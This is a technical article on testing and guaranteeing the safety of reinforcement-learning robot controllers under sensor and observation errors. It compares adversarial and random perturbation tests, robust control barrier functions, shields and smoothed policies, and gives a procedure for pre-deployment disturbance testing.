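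Liu and colleagues tried to make the penalty target safety by using their own two perturbations in it. The results were erratic, and on Ant-Circle both versions failed to learn, with rewards below 1. Both had zero cost there only because the robots did almost nothing. Liu and colleagues rightly left such policies out of their safety ranking.

Andam and colleagues call the weight of the penalty one of the most important settings in this kind of training. Developers usually choose it by trial and error and then keep it fixed. Their method instead adjusts the weight during training, raising it when the policy isn't robust enough, as the Lagrangian method adjusts the multiplier on safety cost. This may make smoothness methods less erratic, but the constraint is on worst-case reward, so it doesn't directly limit violations.

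### Other algorithms and newer tests

Liu and colleagues found the same weakness as in PPO-Lagrangian in three other safe RL algorithms, which they tested on Car-Run and Car-Circle. First-order constrained optimisation in policy space (FOCOPS) had no violations on either task without noise, but costs of 27 and 31 under the cost-maximising perturbation. For constrained variational policy optimisation (CVPO), the cost rose from 0.02 on both tasks to 23 and 98. For SAC-Lagrangian, which combines SAC with a learned penalty on safety cost, it rose from about 0.3 to 168 on Car-Run in one of its settings. Worst-case training brought the FOCOPS costs below 2.

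In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on PPO-Lagrangian with ten seeds instead of five, using the car and a rolling ball. On Car-Run, random noise raised the average cost from 0 to 54.52, and the cost-maximising perturbation raised it to 282. On Ball-Circle, the average cost was 7.78 without noise, 7.16 with random noise and 76.36 with the cost-maximising perturbation. A tester who used only random noise would have concluded that the ball policies were insensitive to observation errors.

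On Car-Circle under random noise, Xu and colleagues measured a cost of 0.22, while Liu and colleagues measured 29.56. Differences in the trained policies or the test settings could explain the gap. Either way, one study's result for an algorithm can't replace testing the policy a developer plans to use.

Xu and colleagues also tested perturbations that can change only gradually from one step to the next, more like drift. Policies were again safest against the type of perturbation used in their training. On Ball-Run, policies trained against the ordinary cost-maximising perturbation had a cost of 4.58 when tested against it and 29.32 against the gradual kind. The paper's own method, which trains against gradual perturbations, had a cost of 1.56 against the gradual kind and 6.62 against the ordinary one, where it did slightly worse than the older training.

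### Tests on a physical robot

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared random and targeted perturbations on five simulated tasks, at three perturbation sizes each. The targeted perturbations caused more safety cost than every random alternative in 12 of the 15 conditions. In seven conditions they also did more harm than both of Liu and colleagues' perturbations, which is further evidence that those two don't reach the worst case.

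In the other three conditions, Car-Run at the smallest size and Drone-Run at the two smaller sizes, random noise did more damage than the targeted perturbation. A targeted test can therefore miss a problem that random noise would reveal, so running both is safer than relying on the targeted test alone.

Reward was again a poor indicator of safety. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the largest perturbation reduced the average reward only from 256.5 to 246.7, while the safety cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93. The total cost can also be misleading when episodes end early. As the perturbations on Drone-Circle grew, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The cost per step kept rising, but the total cost eventually fell because the drone no longer flew long enough to accumulate many violations. Early endings may also explain why Drone-Circle has the lowest worst-case cost in Liu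 and colleagues' results.

The physical test used a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its controller had learned on the robot itself, using PPO-Lagrangian with a limit on how often it could speed. Each run lasted up to 300 steps. The perturbations affected the measured speed and turning rate, as well as a compressed version of the camera image. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under the targeted perturbation. It stayed on the track in all five runs with random noise of the same maximum size and in all 20 runs without disturbance.

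Five runs is a small sample. A robot that left the track in 40% of runs would still complete all five about 8% of the time. But the difference from 17 failures in 19 runs is too large to be luck. Random noise twice as large still caused no exits in nine runs.

The trial doesn't show whether a real sensor fault could produce such errors. Fan, Jiang and colleagues let software process the camera image, then altered the numbers it sent to the controller, as someone who had compromised that software could. They didn't test attacks on the camera. A dirty lens or bad lighting also changes those numbers, but not necessarily in the directions that send the robot off the track.

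The paper also tested defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released, and it reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which training works. The average costs under the targeted perturbation, with ε = 0.10, were:

| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disturbance | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Cost-maximising perturbation | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
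| SA-PPOL | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| SA-PPOL with the cost-maximising perturbation | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

In this test, the smoothness penalty improved safety on every task, while worst-case training did little or made safety worse. One likely reason is the size of the perturbations, which were two to four times larger than those Liu and colleagues report using in training (0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone). Another is chance, because each entry comes from a single trained policy. The smoother policies also earned less reward without disturbances, with one earning 553 on Drone-Run against 1,137 for the ordinary policy.

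In both studies, training on random noise gave little protection against a targeted error. The studies also provide some support for leaving a safety margin. FOCOPS policies that drove more slowly on Car-Run had no violations under the targeted perturbation up to ε = 0.10. At ε = 0.20, their costs were 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster PPO-Lagrangian policy.

### The case for and against worst-case tests

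One objection to worst-case tests is that errors caused by heat and vibration don't target a policy's weaknesses, so they won't be the most harmful possible in every reading at every step. A worst-case test may therefore reject a controller that would work safely for years. Training for the worst case can also reduce performance unnecessarily. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call such training overly conservative and propose robustness to most perturbations rather than all of them. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) reports that earlier researchers had judged worst-case training a net loss for robots' overall performance.

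The objection is strong against treating the worst-case cost as a forecast. The worst-case cost on Ant-Run is 65.56, but the random test suggests that a robot with ordinary sensor noise would have about two violations per episode.

Worst-case search is useful for finding failures because random testing is slow when failures are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test of 300,000 episodes, roughly as many as its training had taken, would have had about a 7% chance of including no falls. A search guided by failures from earlier in training typically took 33 episodes to find a fall. These falls came from unlucky starting postures rather than sensor errors, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare failure.

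Another advantage over Liu and colleagues' perturbations was that the search covered only starting postures the robot could encounter, so nobody could dismiss the failures as impossible. Uesato and colleagues could also estimate how often the failures would happen. If a search tries a posture 1,000 times more often than it would naturally occur, a fall from that posture counts as a thousandth of a fall. With this correction, they needed about 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

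Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated scenario where another vehicle cuts in ahead. They added Gaussian noise to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance. The truck never collided in 2,000 runs with random noise.

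Two search methods then looked for noise that would cause a collision, favouring noise that was likely to occur. One produced collisions in about 95% of 300 runs, but mostly through similar and very improbable sequences of errors. The other produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but their noise was about as probable as the noise in the random runs, so such collisions could also occur without an adversary. Both methods first needed 1,000 training runs, which reduced their saving over random testing, but 2,000 random runs had produced no collisions.

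This seems the best answer to the dispute, but it has weaknesses. The search is only as realistic as its noise model, and Warner and colleagues set theirs at an upper limit on acceptable sensor error instead of measuring a real sensor. A search can also miss whole types of failure. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a search that soon drew most of its training data from the scenario where collisions were most common, and then missed failures involving vehicles from other directions.

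Worst-case results are also worth taking seriously without an adversary, because a bias that lasts a whole run is more likely to resemble the worst case than errors that change at random on every step. If only one reading matters, such as speed, a bias has an even chance of pointing in the harmful direction. If the danger depends on 17 readings, all 17 biases would have the harmful signs in only about one in 131,000 robots, although a partial match might be enough to cause violations.

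Neither Liu and colleagues nor Fan, Jiang and colleagues weighted their perturbations by how likely they were. For Ant-Run, the cost is 2.24 under independent errors and at least 120.68 under the worst errors of the same size. Which figure is closer to the robot's real behaviour depends on how its sensors fail.

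## Safety guarantees that allow for observation error

If a speed estimate is never off by more than 0.1 metres per second, a robot can obey a speed limit of 2.0 metres per second by keeping its measured speed below 1.9. This argument adds a stated limit on the error, and a margin based on that limit, to a nominal guarantee. When the error has no upper limit, the guarantee can only give a probability of staying safe. Researchers have proved results of this kind for safety filters, policies that run with noise added to their observations, and policies that pass a worst-case test.

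### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, written *h*, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter limits how fast *h* can fall. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, accept an action *u* in state *x* if:

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

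Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. *h* is allowed to fall quickly when the system is far from danger but not at all at the boundary, so the system can't cross it.

Suppose a robot drives along a straight line and must not pass the 2-metre mark. Its position is *x*, its speed is *u*, and the remaining distance is *h* = 2 − *x*, which falls at the rate *u*. With α(*h*) = *h*, the condition becomes *u* ≤ 2 − *x*. The robot may travel at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is at 1.5 metres, and it must stop at 2 metres.

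Suppose the position estimate is 0.4 metres too low. When the robot is at 1.9 metres, the estimate is 1.5 metres, so the filter allows 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.1. At the 2-metre mark, it still allows 0.4 metres per second, and the robot stops near 2.4 metres. The filter approves all of these actions because the estimated position never passes 2 metres.

### The measurement-robust condition

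A filter can avoid this mistake by accepting an action only if it is safe for every state that could have produced the estimate. Checking all those states separately is usually impractical. Dean and colleagues instead evaluate the condition at the estimate *x̂* and subtract a margin large enough to cover the others:

*ḣ*(*x̂*, *u*) − ε(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*₃‖*u*‖) ≥ −α(*h*(*x̂*))

The largest possible distance between the estimate and the true state is ε. The three constants limit how fast parts of the condition can change between nearby states: *L*₁ applies to the system's own motion, *L*₂ to α(*h*), and *L*₃ to the effect of the control on *h*. *L*₃ multiplies ‖*u*‖, the size of the action, because a strong action does more harm if its effect differs from the filter's prediction. A function *h* is a measurement-robust control barrier function if there is always an action that satisfies this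 condition.

For the robot on the line, *L*₁ and *L*₃ are zero and *L*₂ is 1. With ε = 0.4, the condition is *u* ≤ 1.6 − *x̂*. The true stopping point depends on the actual error:

| Position estimate | Ordinary filter stops at | Robust filter stops at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 m too low | 2.4 m | 2.0 m |
| Exact | 2.0 m | 1.6 m |
| 0.4 m too high | 1.6 m | 1.2 m |

With the robust filter, the robot never passes the mark, but it may stop up to 0.8 metres short, which is twice the error bound.

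In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the same 2-metre limit on a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled machine. In simulation, they set the position estimate 0.4 metres too low and drove the Segway forward at 1 metre per second. The Segway crossed the limit after 3 seconds with the ordinary filter but stayed within it with the robust filter. A physical Segway that estimated its position with a camera gave the same result, except that it took 6.7 seconds to cross the limit with the ordinary filter. The team chose 0.4 metres as an upper bound on the camera's error, which they had measured with a motion-capture system.

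The Segway's filter was less rigorous than the theorem because Cosner and colleagues estimated some of the constants by sampling states in simulation and taking the steepest slope they found, which could miss a steeper one. The error bound can also be too small. Dean and colleagues trained a model on 800 camera images to estimate a simulated Segway's position and tilt, and their filter assumed a maximum error of 0.2. The largest error in the run was 0.201, so the guarantee no longer strictly applied, although the Segway stayed safe. They point out that machine learning research mostly studies average error, whereas a robust filter needs a bound that holds at every point.

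### When no action is safe enough

A large enough error can leave the filter with no acceptable action. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026) give an example in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*. Their system drifts away from zero and has to stay between −1 and 1. Its state *x* changes at the rate *x* + *u*, so the controller must push it back towards zero. They use *h* = 1 − *x*² and α(*h*) = *h*.

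Suppose the estimate is 0 and may be wrong by up to 0.6. The condition requires *u* to be −0.07 or lower if the true state is 0.6, and at least 0.07 if it is −0.6, so no action satisfies both requirements. With a steeper α, some action would satisfy both. But if the error can reach 1, the state may be at either edge, and no choice of α helps.

A filter can also start with safe actions available and run out of them later. In a two-dimensional example, Nanayakkara and colleagues used a filter that always found an acceptable action when one existed, but several simulated runs drifted into a region that had none. They added further barrier functions to keep the system where the controller can determine which direction to push. In simulation, this kept the system safe with errors of up to 0.5 in each coordinate.

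The solution puts part of the safe set off limits. The proof also assumes the controller can apply as much force as it needs, but real motors have a maximum torque. The claim that the method works at any level of uncertainty therefore holds only for idealised machines.

Another approach lets the developer design the filter without knowing the error bound. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, add a margin that grows with the control's influence on *h*. They prove that the system stays within the original safe set when errors are small, and within a slightly bigger set when errors are somewhat larger. For the robot on the line, their margin could again amount to 0.4 metres. An unexpected error of 0.5 metres would then carry the robot to 2.1 metres. The developer still needs an error bound to know how much bigger the set is.

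A simulated wheeled robot drove along a corridor with an error that made it appear closer to the middle than it was. With an ordinary filter, the robot left the corridor at an error setting of only 0.1. With a large margin and the same error, it stayed near the centre line but did not follow its planned route. Increasing the margin further can reduce safety, because the controller then reacts sharply to tiny changes in the estimate.

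### Why Gaussian errors allow only a probability

All the robust filters above assume a maximum error, but Gaussian noise has no maximum. If σ is 0.1 metres, a bound of 0.4 metres is four standard deviations, and about one error in 16,000 exceeds it. The filter on the physical Segway ran 250 times per second. If the error were independent each time, it would exceed the bound about once a minute.

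An observation error that exceeds the bound for a single step may not matter. If it exceeds the bound by 0.05 metres for one 4-millisecond step, the robot on the line moves 0.2 millimetres further than it should. A lasting error is more serious because it can exceed the bound for the whole run.

A developer can instead choose a bound that will probably hold for the whole run. The chance that any error exceeds the bound is at most the sum of the chances at each step. An hour at 250 readings per second contains 900,000 readings, and a bound of 5.7σ keeps the total chance to about 1% while increasing the margin only from 0.40 to 0.57 metres. However, this assumes that errors are still Gaussian at 5.7σ. An error that large should occur about once in 100 hours, so checking the assumption would take hundreds of hours of recordings. If the sensor's errors have heavy tails, they would exceed the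 bound much sooner.

Nanayakkara and colleagues say that probabilistic guarantees are of limited use where safety has to be absolute. That is true mathematically, but the maximum error for a real camera is also estimated from data, so an absolute guarantee that depends on it is only as certain as the estimate.

### Shields for noisy or incomplete observations

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, designed a shield for systems with Gaussian sensor noise of known variance. It learns a model of the system's motion from experience, including how uncertain each prediction is. It also has a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. At each step:

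1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts what would happen if the system took that action and then followed the backup controller for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the system would very probably stay safe and reach the backup region, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller acts instead.

Each step has a small risk allowance, and the chance of any violation during the run is at most the sum of the allowances, even if the risks at different steps are related. An allowance of 0.01% per step guarantees only a 90% chance of staying safe over 1,000 steps. To guarantee 99%, the developer would have to cut the allowance to 0.001%, and the shield would then switch to the backup controller more often.

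The proof assumes that the backup controller keeps the system in its region for every possible sequence of noise. This is hard to reconcile with Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit. The controller's response is proportional to the measured distance from its target, so a large enough error would produce an extreme action. A more careful proof would require the controller to keep the system in the region only when the noise is within some bound, then add the probability of exceeding that bound to the total risk.

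Some observations are incomplete as well as noisy. A camera may not show whether something is behind a parked van. The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each state produces observations with certain probabilities. A cautious shield tracks every state consistent with the observations so far and allows only actions that are safe in all those states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) points out that this approach requires a model of how states produce observations. Such a model is hard to write down for camera images.

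Conformal prediction, the technique in that title, does not need such a model. It uses labelled examples to build a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The guarantee weakens over time, since 100 independent sets at 99% have a 63% chance of missing the true state at least once. It also requires new images to resemble the labelled ones, so it may fail in fog if all the examples came from clear days. The more recent *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem.

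### Smoothed policies

Gaussian noise can also be the source of a guarantee. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy receives it, both in training and in use. The result is a smoothed policy. Suppose that some outcome of an episode, such as staying within the cost limit, has probability *p* when the sensors are accurate and the added noise has standard deviation σ. If the sensors then introduce errors of total size *B*, the probability is still at least:

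Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *B*/σ)

As before, Φ gives probabilities from the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For *p* = 0.99 and *B* = σ = 0.3:

1. Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33
2. 2.33 − 0.3/0.3 = 1.33
3. Φ(1.33) = 0.91

An episode that is safe 99% of the time without sensor error is therefore safe at least 91% of the time with it. The formula covers any form of error, including bias, drift and deliberate attacks, as long as its total size is no more than *B*. It requires no model of the machine and no limit on how sharply the policy's actions can change. It also gives usable numbers, unlike the Lipschitz bounds on added cost, which far exceeded the largest possible cost.

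The formula follows from a worst case in which the episode is safe exactly when the first noise value is below a threshold *c*. This has probability *p* = Φ(*c*/σ), so *c* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*). A sensor error of *B* in the harmful direction raises the noisy reading by *B*, and the probability of staying below the threshold drops to Φ((*c* − *B*)/σ), which equals the formula. Kumar and colleagues prove that no other case is worse. The proof is difficult because an attacker can choose each error after learning how the policy reacted to the earlier ones. Since the worst case can occur, improving the formula requires further assumptions about the task.

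#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the policy run with the added noise. If a developer measures *p* with noise but deploys the policy without it, the formula gives no information about the deployed policy. An ordinary Gaussian noise test therefore does not prove that the noise-free policy is robust, even though it uses the same measurements as the proof.

All the steps of an episode also share *B*. To calculate it, square the size of the error at each step, add up the squares and take the square root. An error of size *e* on each of *T* steps gives *B* = *e*√*T*. For a constant error of 0.03, with *p* = 0.99 and σ = 0.3, the guarantee weakens quickly as episodes get longer:

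| Steps with the error | Total size *B* | Guaranteed probability of a safe episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03 | 98.7% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 91% |
| 400 | 0.60 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 20% |

A bias one-tenth the size of the added noise thus leaves almost no guarantee on a 1,000-step walking task. The policy may still be safe, but the proof can't establish that it is. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem with Pong, a simple video game. Their guarantees were useful for a single point, which takes about 100 steps, but not for a full game.

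More noise reduces *B*/σ, but it also makes the task harder and so tends to lower *p*. In the example with *B* = 0.3, doubling σ to 0.6 improves the guarantee to 94% if *p* falls only to 0.98. If *p* falls to 0.90, the guarantee drops to 78%. Tasks differ greatly in how much noise they tolerate. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) could use a σ of up to 1.0 on the game Freeway, while 0.01 to 0.03 suited Pong. On Walker2d, both of Gu and colleagues' algorithms lost reward at σ = 0.3, so a *p* of 0.99 might not be achievable there.

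Developers have to estimate *p* from test episodes, and a small test gives a weaker guarantee. After 100 safe episodes in a row, a developer can be 95% confident that *p* is at least 0.97. With *B* = σ, this guarantees only an 81% chance of a safe episode. After 10,000 safe episodes in a row, the guaranteed chance rises to 99.2%. If the episodes come from a simulator, the guarantee also depends on the simulator being accurate.

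Kumar and colleagues applied the method to reward, but the formula holds for any yes-or-no outcome, including whether an episode stays within a cost limit. It can also give an upper limit on the average cost. For example, if 99% of noisy episodes have a cost of 0 and the rest have a cost of 100, the average is 1. With *B* = σ, at most 9% of episodes can have a cost of 100, so the average stays below 10.

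#### Guarantees for single actions

Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for errors of up to ε on each of *H* steps, with ε√*H* in place of *B*. They also certify individual actions, which avoids the shared total. Their method applies to policies that choose from a short list of actions by estimating each action's value. At every step, it averages these estimates over many noisy copies of the observation and picks the action with the highest average.

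Suppose the values range from 0 to 1, the best action averages 0.9, the next best averages 0.6 and σ is 0.1. Then no error smaller than σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)) ≈ 0.05 can change the choice. If the error stays below the certified size at every step and the environment has no randomness, the episode goes exactly as it would have without error. This can work for long episodes, but one step with two nearly equal actions is enough to invalidate this guarantee. In that case, Wu and colleagues search through all the episodes that could result, which takes more computation as the possibilities multiply. The method also needs a list of separate actions, whereas most robot controllers choose from a continuous range.

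Later work has looked for better bounds on the same kind of policy. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses optimisation to bound the average reward directly.

### Worst-case testing as a proof

A worst-case test would amount to a proof if it were exact, as Liu and colleagues state in Remark 1 of their paper. Let ν* be the sensor error, within a stated size, that gives a policy π its highest average cost. If C(π∘ν*) ≤ *d*, then by the definition of ν*, C(π∘ν) ≤ *d* for every other error ν within that size.

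The second half of the remark is about the error that maximises reward. If the policy meets the cost limit under that error, no error of the same size can make it "tempting", which means getting more reward than the best safe policy. This result is weaker, because a policy can get little reward and still be unsafe. On Drone-Circle, where the cost limit was 5, policies trained against the reward-maximising error had an average cost of 2.44 under that error but 6.77 under the cost-maximising one.

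The difficulty is finding ν*. Liu and colleagues search for it with a critic, a neural network that estimates future cost. At each step they adjust the observation, following the critic's gradient, until the policy's action has the highest estimated cost they can find. This can miss the true worst case for several reasons:

- The critic's estimates may be wrong, especially in dangerous states that the policy rarely visited during training.
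- Following a gradient can end at an error that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall.
- The critic estimates the cost of one bad action followed by accurate observations, whereas the sensor goes on making errors. An error that does little harm now might set up a much worse one later.

A cost of 40 against a limit of 5 proves that the policy is unsafe under observation errors of the size tested, but a policy with a cost of 2 may still be unsafe under them. Most of the trained policies that passed the cost-maximising test failed the reward-maximising one.

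For a system with a small number of states, a tester could calculate ν* exactly, because choosing errors against a fixed policy is a reinforcement learning problem with the false observation as the action and the safety cost as the reward. Robots with continuous sensor readings are far too complex for an exact calculation. Even an exact result would cover only the average cost.

### Choosing between the methods

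| | Robust safety filter | Smoothed policy | Worst-case testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it assumes | A model of the machine, a maximum error per step and an available safe action | A maximum total error per episode, with noise always on | A maximum error per step and an exact search |
| What it guarantees | The machine never leaves the safe set | A minimum probability of a safe episode | An average cost within the limit |
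| Computing cost | A small optimisation at every control step | Thousands of noisy episodes before deployment, then almost nothing | A trained critic and a search at every test step, repeated throughout training if the policy learns against the errors |
| Lost performance | The machine stays further from the boundary | The policy acts on noisier observations | None from the test itself, but often a large loss of reward from training to pass it |

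The robust filter gives the strongest guarantee for a machine with well-understood dynamics and a modest number of measured quantities, and it ran fast enough on the Segway's onboard computer. Smoothing suits short tasks that have no reliable model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, worst-case training protected policies better than training with random noise did, but it provides evidence rather than a guarantee when the search for the worst case is approximate.

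All of these methods require someone to specify a maximum error, and some faults exceed any reasonable choice. Suppose the position sensor of the robot on the line sticks at 1 metre. The robust filter, with its 0.4-metre margin, keeps allowing 0.6 metres per second. The true error passes 0.4 metres after 0.7 seconds, and the robot crosses the 2-metre mark one second later. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes the error stays within the margin, but only a separate check for stuck readings would have stopped the robot.

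## Designing and reading a disturbance test before deployment

A robust safety filter needs an error bound and a disturbance test needs an error model, and both should come from the machine's own sensors. With that information, a developer can test a finished policy in seven steps:

1. Freeze the policy, with any randomness in its actions set as it will be in use.
2. Estimate each sensor's error from logs, including how long errors last.
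3. Add the disturbance where errors enter the real machine, which may be before or after the state estimator.
4. Run the policy without disturbance from a varied set of starting conditions.
5. Repeat the same runs with increasing amounts of error, from zero to well past the measured level.
6. Test the faults that random noise leaves out, such as bias in both directions, delay, lost readings and stuck sensors.
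7. Search for the most harmful errors of a realistic size.

Any further training produces a new policy, and the old results no longer apply to it.

### Measuring the sensor's error

The most direct method, which Kaufmann and colleagues used for their racing drone, is to compare the machine's estimates with motion-capture measurements. For each run, the developer calculates the average error, the spread around it and the correlation between successive errors. The runs should cover the speeds, lighting and temperatures that the machine will meet in use.

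The number of start-ups can matter more than the number of readings. A standard deviation estimated from *n* independent values is typically off by a fraction of about 1/√(2(*n* − 1)), which is less than 1% for 10,000 independent readings. But if all the readings come from one run, they contain only one example of a bias that changes at each start-up. With ten start-ups, the estimated standard deviation of that bias is typically off by about 24%.

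A developer without a reference system can still measure the noise and any constant offset in a robot's speed readings by logging them while it is parked, when its true speed is zero. These logs don't show errors that appear only in motion, such as those from slipping wheels.

*Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) takes a different approach for a simulated aircraft. It sets the noise for each sensor channel from the largest value the quantity can take and a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels:

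σ = *X*ₘₐₓ / 10^(35/20) ≈ 0.018 *X*ₘₐₓ

For a speed of up to 10 metres per second, σ would be 0.18. This is better than using the same σ for every unit, but the ratio is an assumption, and a particular sensor may be much more or less accurate.

The noise level can also come from a safety requirement. Warner and colleagues, who used this method for their self-driving truck, argue that any sensor meeting the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That holds only if smaller errors always do less harm. A sensor with a small error that is always in the same direction could meet a limit on error size and still be more dangerous than a sensor with larger random errors.

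### Where to add the disturbance

If the real machine passes its sensor readings through a filter, the test should disturb the raw readings and run the same filter. Adding independent noise to the filter's output would not reproduce the lasting errors that filters create.

The calculations between sensor and policy can also amplify noise. *From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation* (2026) tested a learned controller in simulation with increasing measurement noise. The controller had no failures when the noise had a standard deviation σ of up to 0.0001 on one measurement and 0.001 on another. When both were ten times larger, its commands reached their limits and it failed the hardest case. The main cause was a step that estimated a rate of change by subtracting the previous reading from the current one. If each reading has independent noise σ and the readings are Δ*t* apart, the estimated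 rate has noise of √2σ/Δ*t*. With σ = 0.001 and a time step of 0.01 seconds, that is 0.14. A tester who added the noise after this calculation would not have found the problem.

When a simulator can't produce realistic raw data, especially camera images, the tester can record the real estimator's errors and add them to the simulated true state. Replaying whole stretches of recorded errors preserves how long they last. Any safety filter should receive the same disturbed estimate, as it would on the machine.

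### Increasing the error

Using the same starting conditions at every noise level makes small changes in cost easier to detect. Suppose the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 10, and the costs of matched episodes with and without noise have a correlation of 0.8. With 100 episodes at each level, the difference in average cost has a standard error of about 0.6. With unmatched starting conditions, the standard error would be 1.4, and the tester would need five times as many episodes for the same precision.

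The disturbance levels should be multiples of the measured sensor error, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Levels above 1 allow for ageing sensors and mistakes in the measurement. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) includes a feature that automatically strengthens a disturbance step by step to find where a controller fails. Its examples are wind gusts and heavier loads, but the same procedure works for sensor error.

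The number of tests grows quickly when disturbances are combined, since four disturbances at six levels each make 1,296 combinations. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) reduces this number by repeatedly adding tests between neighbouring settings where one run succeeded and the other failed, until the boundary between success and failure lies between adjacent levels. To check the method, the researchers also ran the full grid of 1,152 trials with the same policy. Any such search can miss a small region of failure surrounded by successes, so the initial grid shouldn't be too coarse.

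### Software for the test

The simulator safe-control-gym can run much of this test on a cart-pole or a simplified quadrotor. Yuan and colleagues designed it to check the constraints at every step and return the result with the observation. A configuration file stores the constraints, disturbances and starting conditions, so another tester can repeat the experiment. White noise can simulate random sensor error, and the step disturbance can simulate sensor bias. The tester would have to add delays and lost readings, which aren't built in. Yuan and colleagues' robustness experiment varied the pole's length and added noise to the actions, so it doesn't show how their controllers handle sensor error.

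Robust-Gymnasium, the benchmark suite by Gu and colleagues, has a wider range of robots, and nine of its tasks have safety constraints. Users can apply a disturbance at every step, at intervals or in selected episodes, and can combine sensor noise with changes to the environment, although not every task supports every disturbance. They can simulate a sensor bias by using Gaussian noise with a non-zero mean and almost no spread. The paper defines a disturbed observation as a function of the current state, so simulating delays and stuck sensors requires extra code that stores earlier readings.

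With either tool, the tester should confirm that the constraint check uses the true state. If the check uses the disturbed observation, it will miss the speed violations that a low-reading sensor causes.

### What to report

A single average can't describe the result, so a report should include at least these measures for every disturbance and level:

| Measure | Calculation | Reason to include it |
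| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean safety cost | Total cost divided by the number of episodes | The cost limit usually applies to this |
| Episodes with a violation | Share of episodes with a cost above zero | The same mean can come from a few bad episodes or many mild ones |
| Violations per step | Total violations divided by total steps run | Episodes may differ in length |
| Worst-tenth cost | Mean cost of the costliest 10% of episodes | A safe average can hide dangerous runs |
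| Reward | Mean total reward | A robot that does nothing may have no violations |
| Early endings | Share of episodes that stop early, with the reasons | A crash can lower the total cost |

Episodes that end early can reverse a comparison of total cost, as they did in the Drone-Circle tests by Fan, Jiang and colleagues. The cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, which would have raised the total from about 28 to 79 over full 300-step episodes.

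The cost may also leave out the worst outcomes. In the same paper's driving task, only speeding added to the cost. Collisions and leaving the road just ended the episode, so a car that crashed immediately could have a cost of zero. The researchers avoided this in their physical robot trial by counting every step lost after the robot left the track as a violation.

The report should also give the change from the undisturbed result and the smallest error at which the policy exceeds its cost limit. "The policy exceeds its limit at 0.6 times the sensor's measured error" is more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the policy than "the cost was 40 at σ = 0.3".

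### How many episodes to run

Suppose a policy violates its constraint in a fraction *p* of episodes. The chance that *n* independent episodes all pass without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this is roughly 3/*n*.

| Episodes without any violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
| --- | --- |
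| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

Fifty clean episodes are weak evidence of safety, because a policy that fails in one of every 20 episodes on average would still have about an 8% chance of passing the test. If 3,000 episodes produce no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 0.1%. A single violation raises it to about 0.16%.

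Simulation makes the first three rows practical. Yuan and colleagues report that one copy of their simulator runs 10 to 20 times faster than real time. At that speed, 3,000 episodes of 20 seconds each take 50 to 100 minutes, and 3 million take 35 to 70 days.

A test with many disturbances needs more episodes per condition, because each 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in 20 bounds at once, a tester can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This doubles the number of clean episodes needed for a 0.1% bound to about 6,000 per condition.

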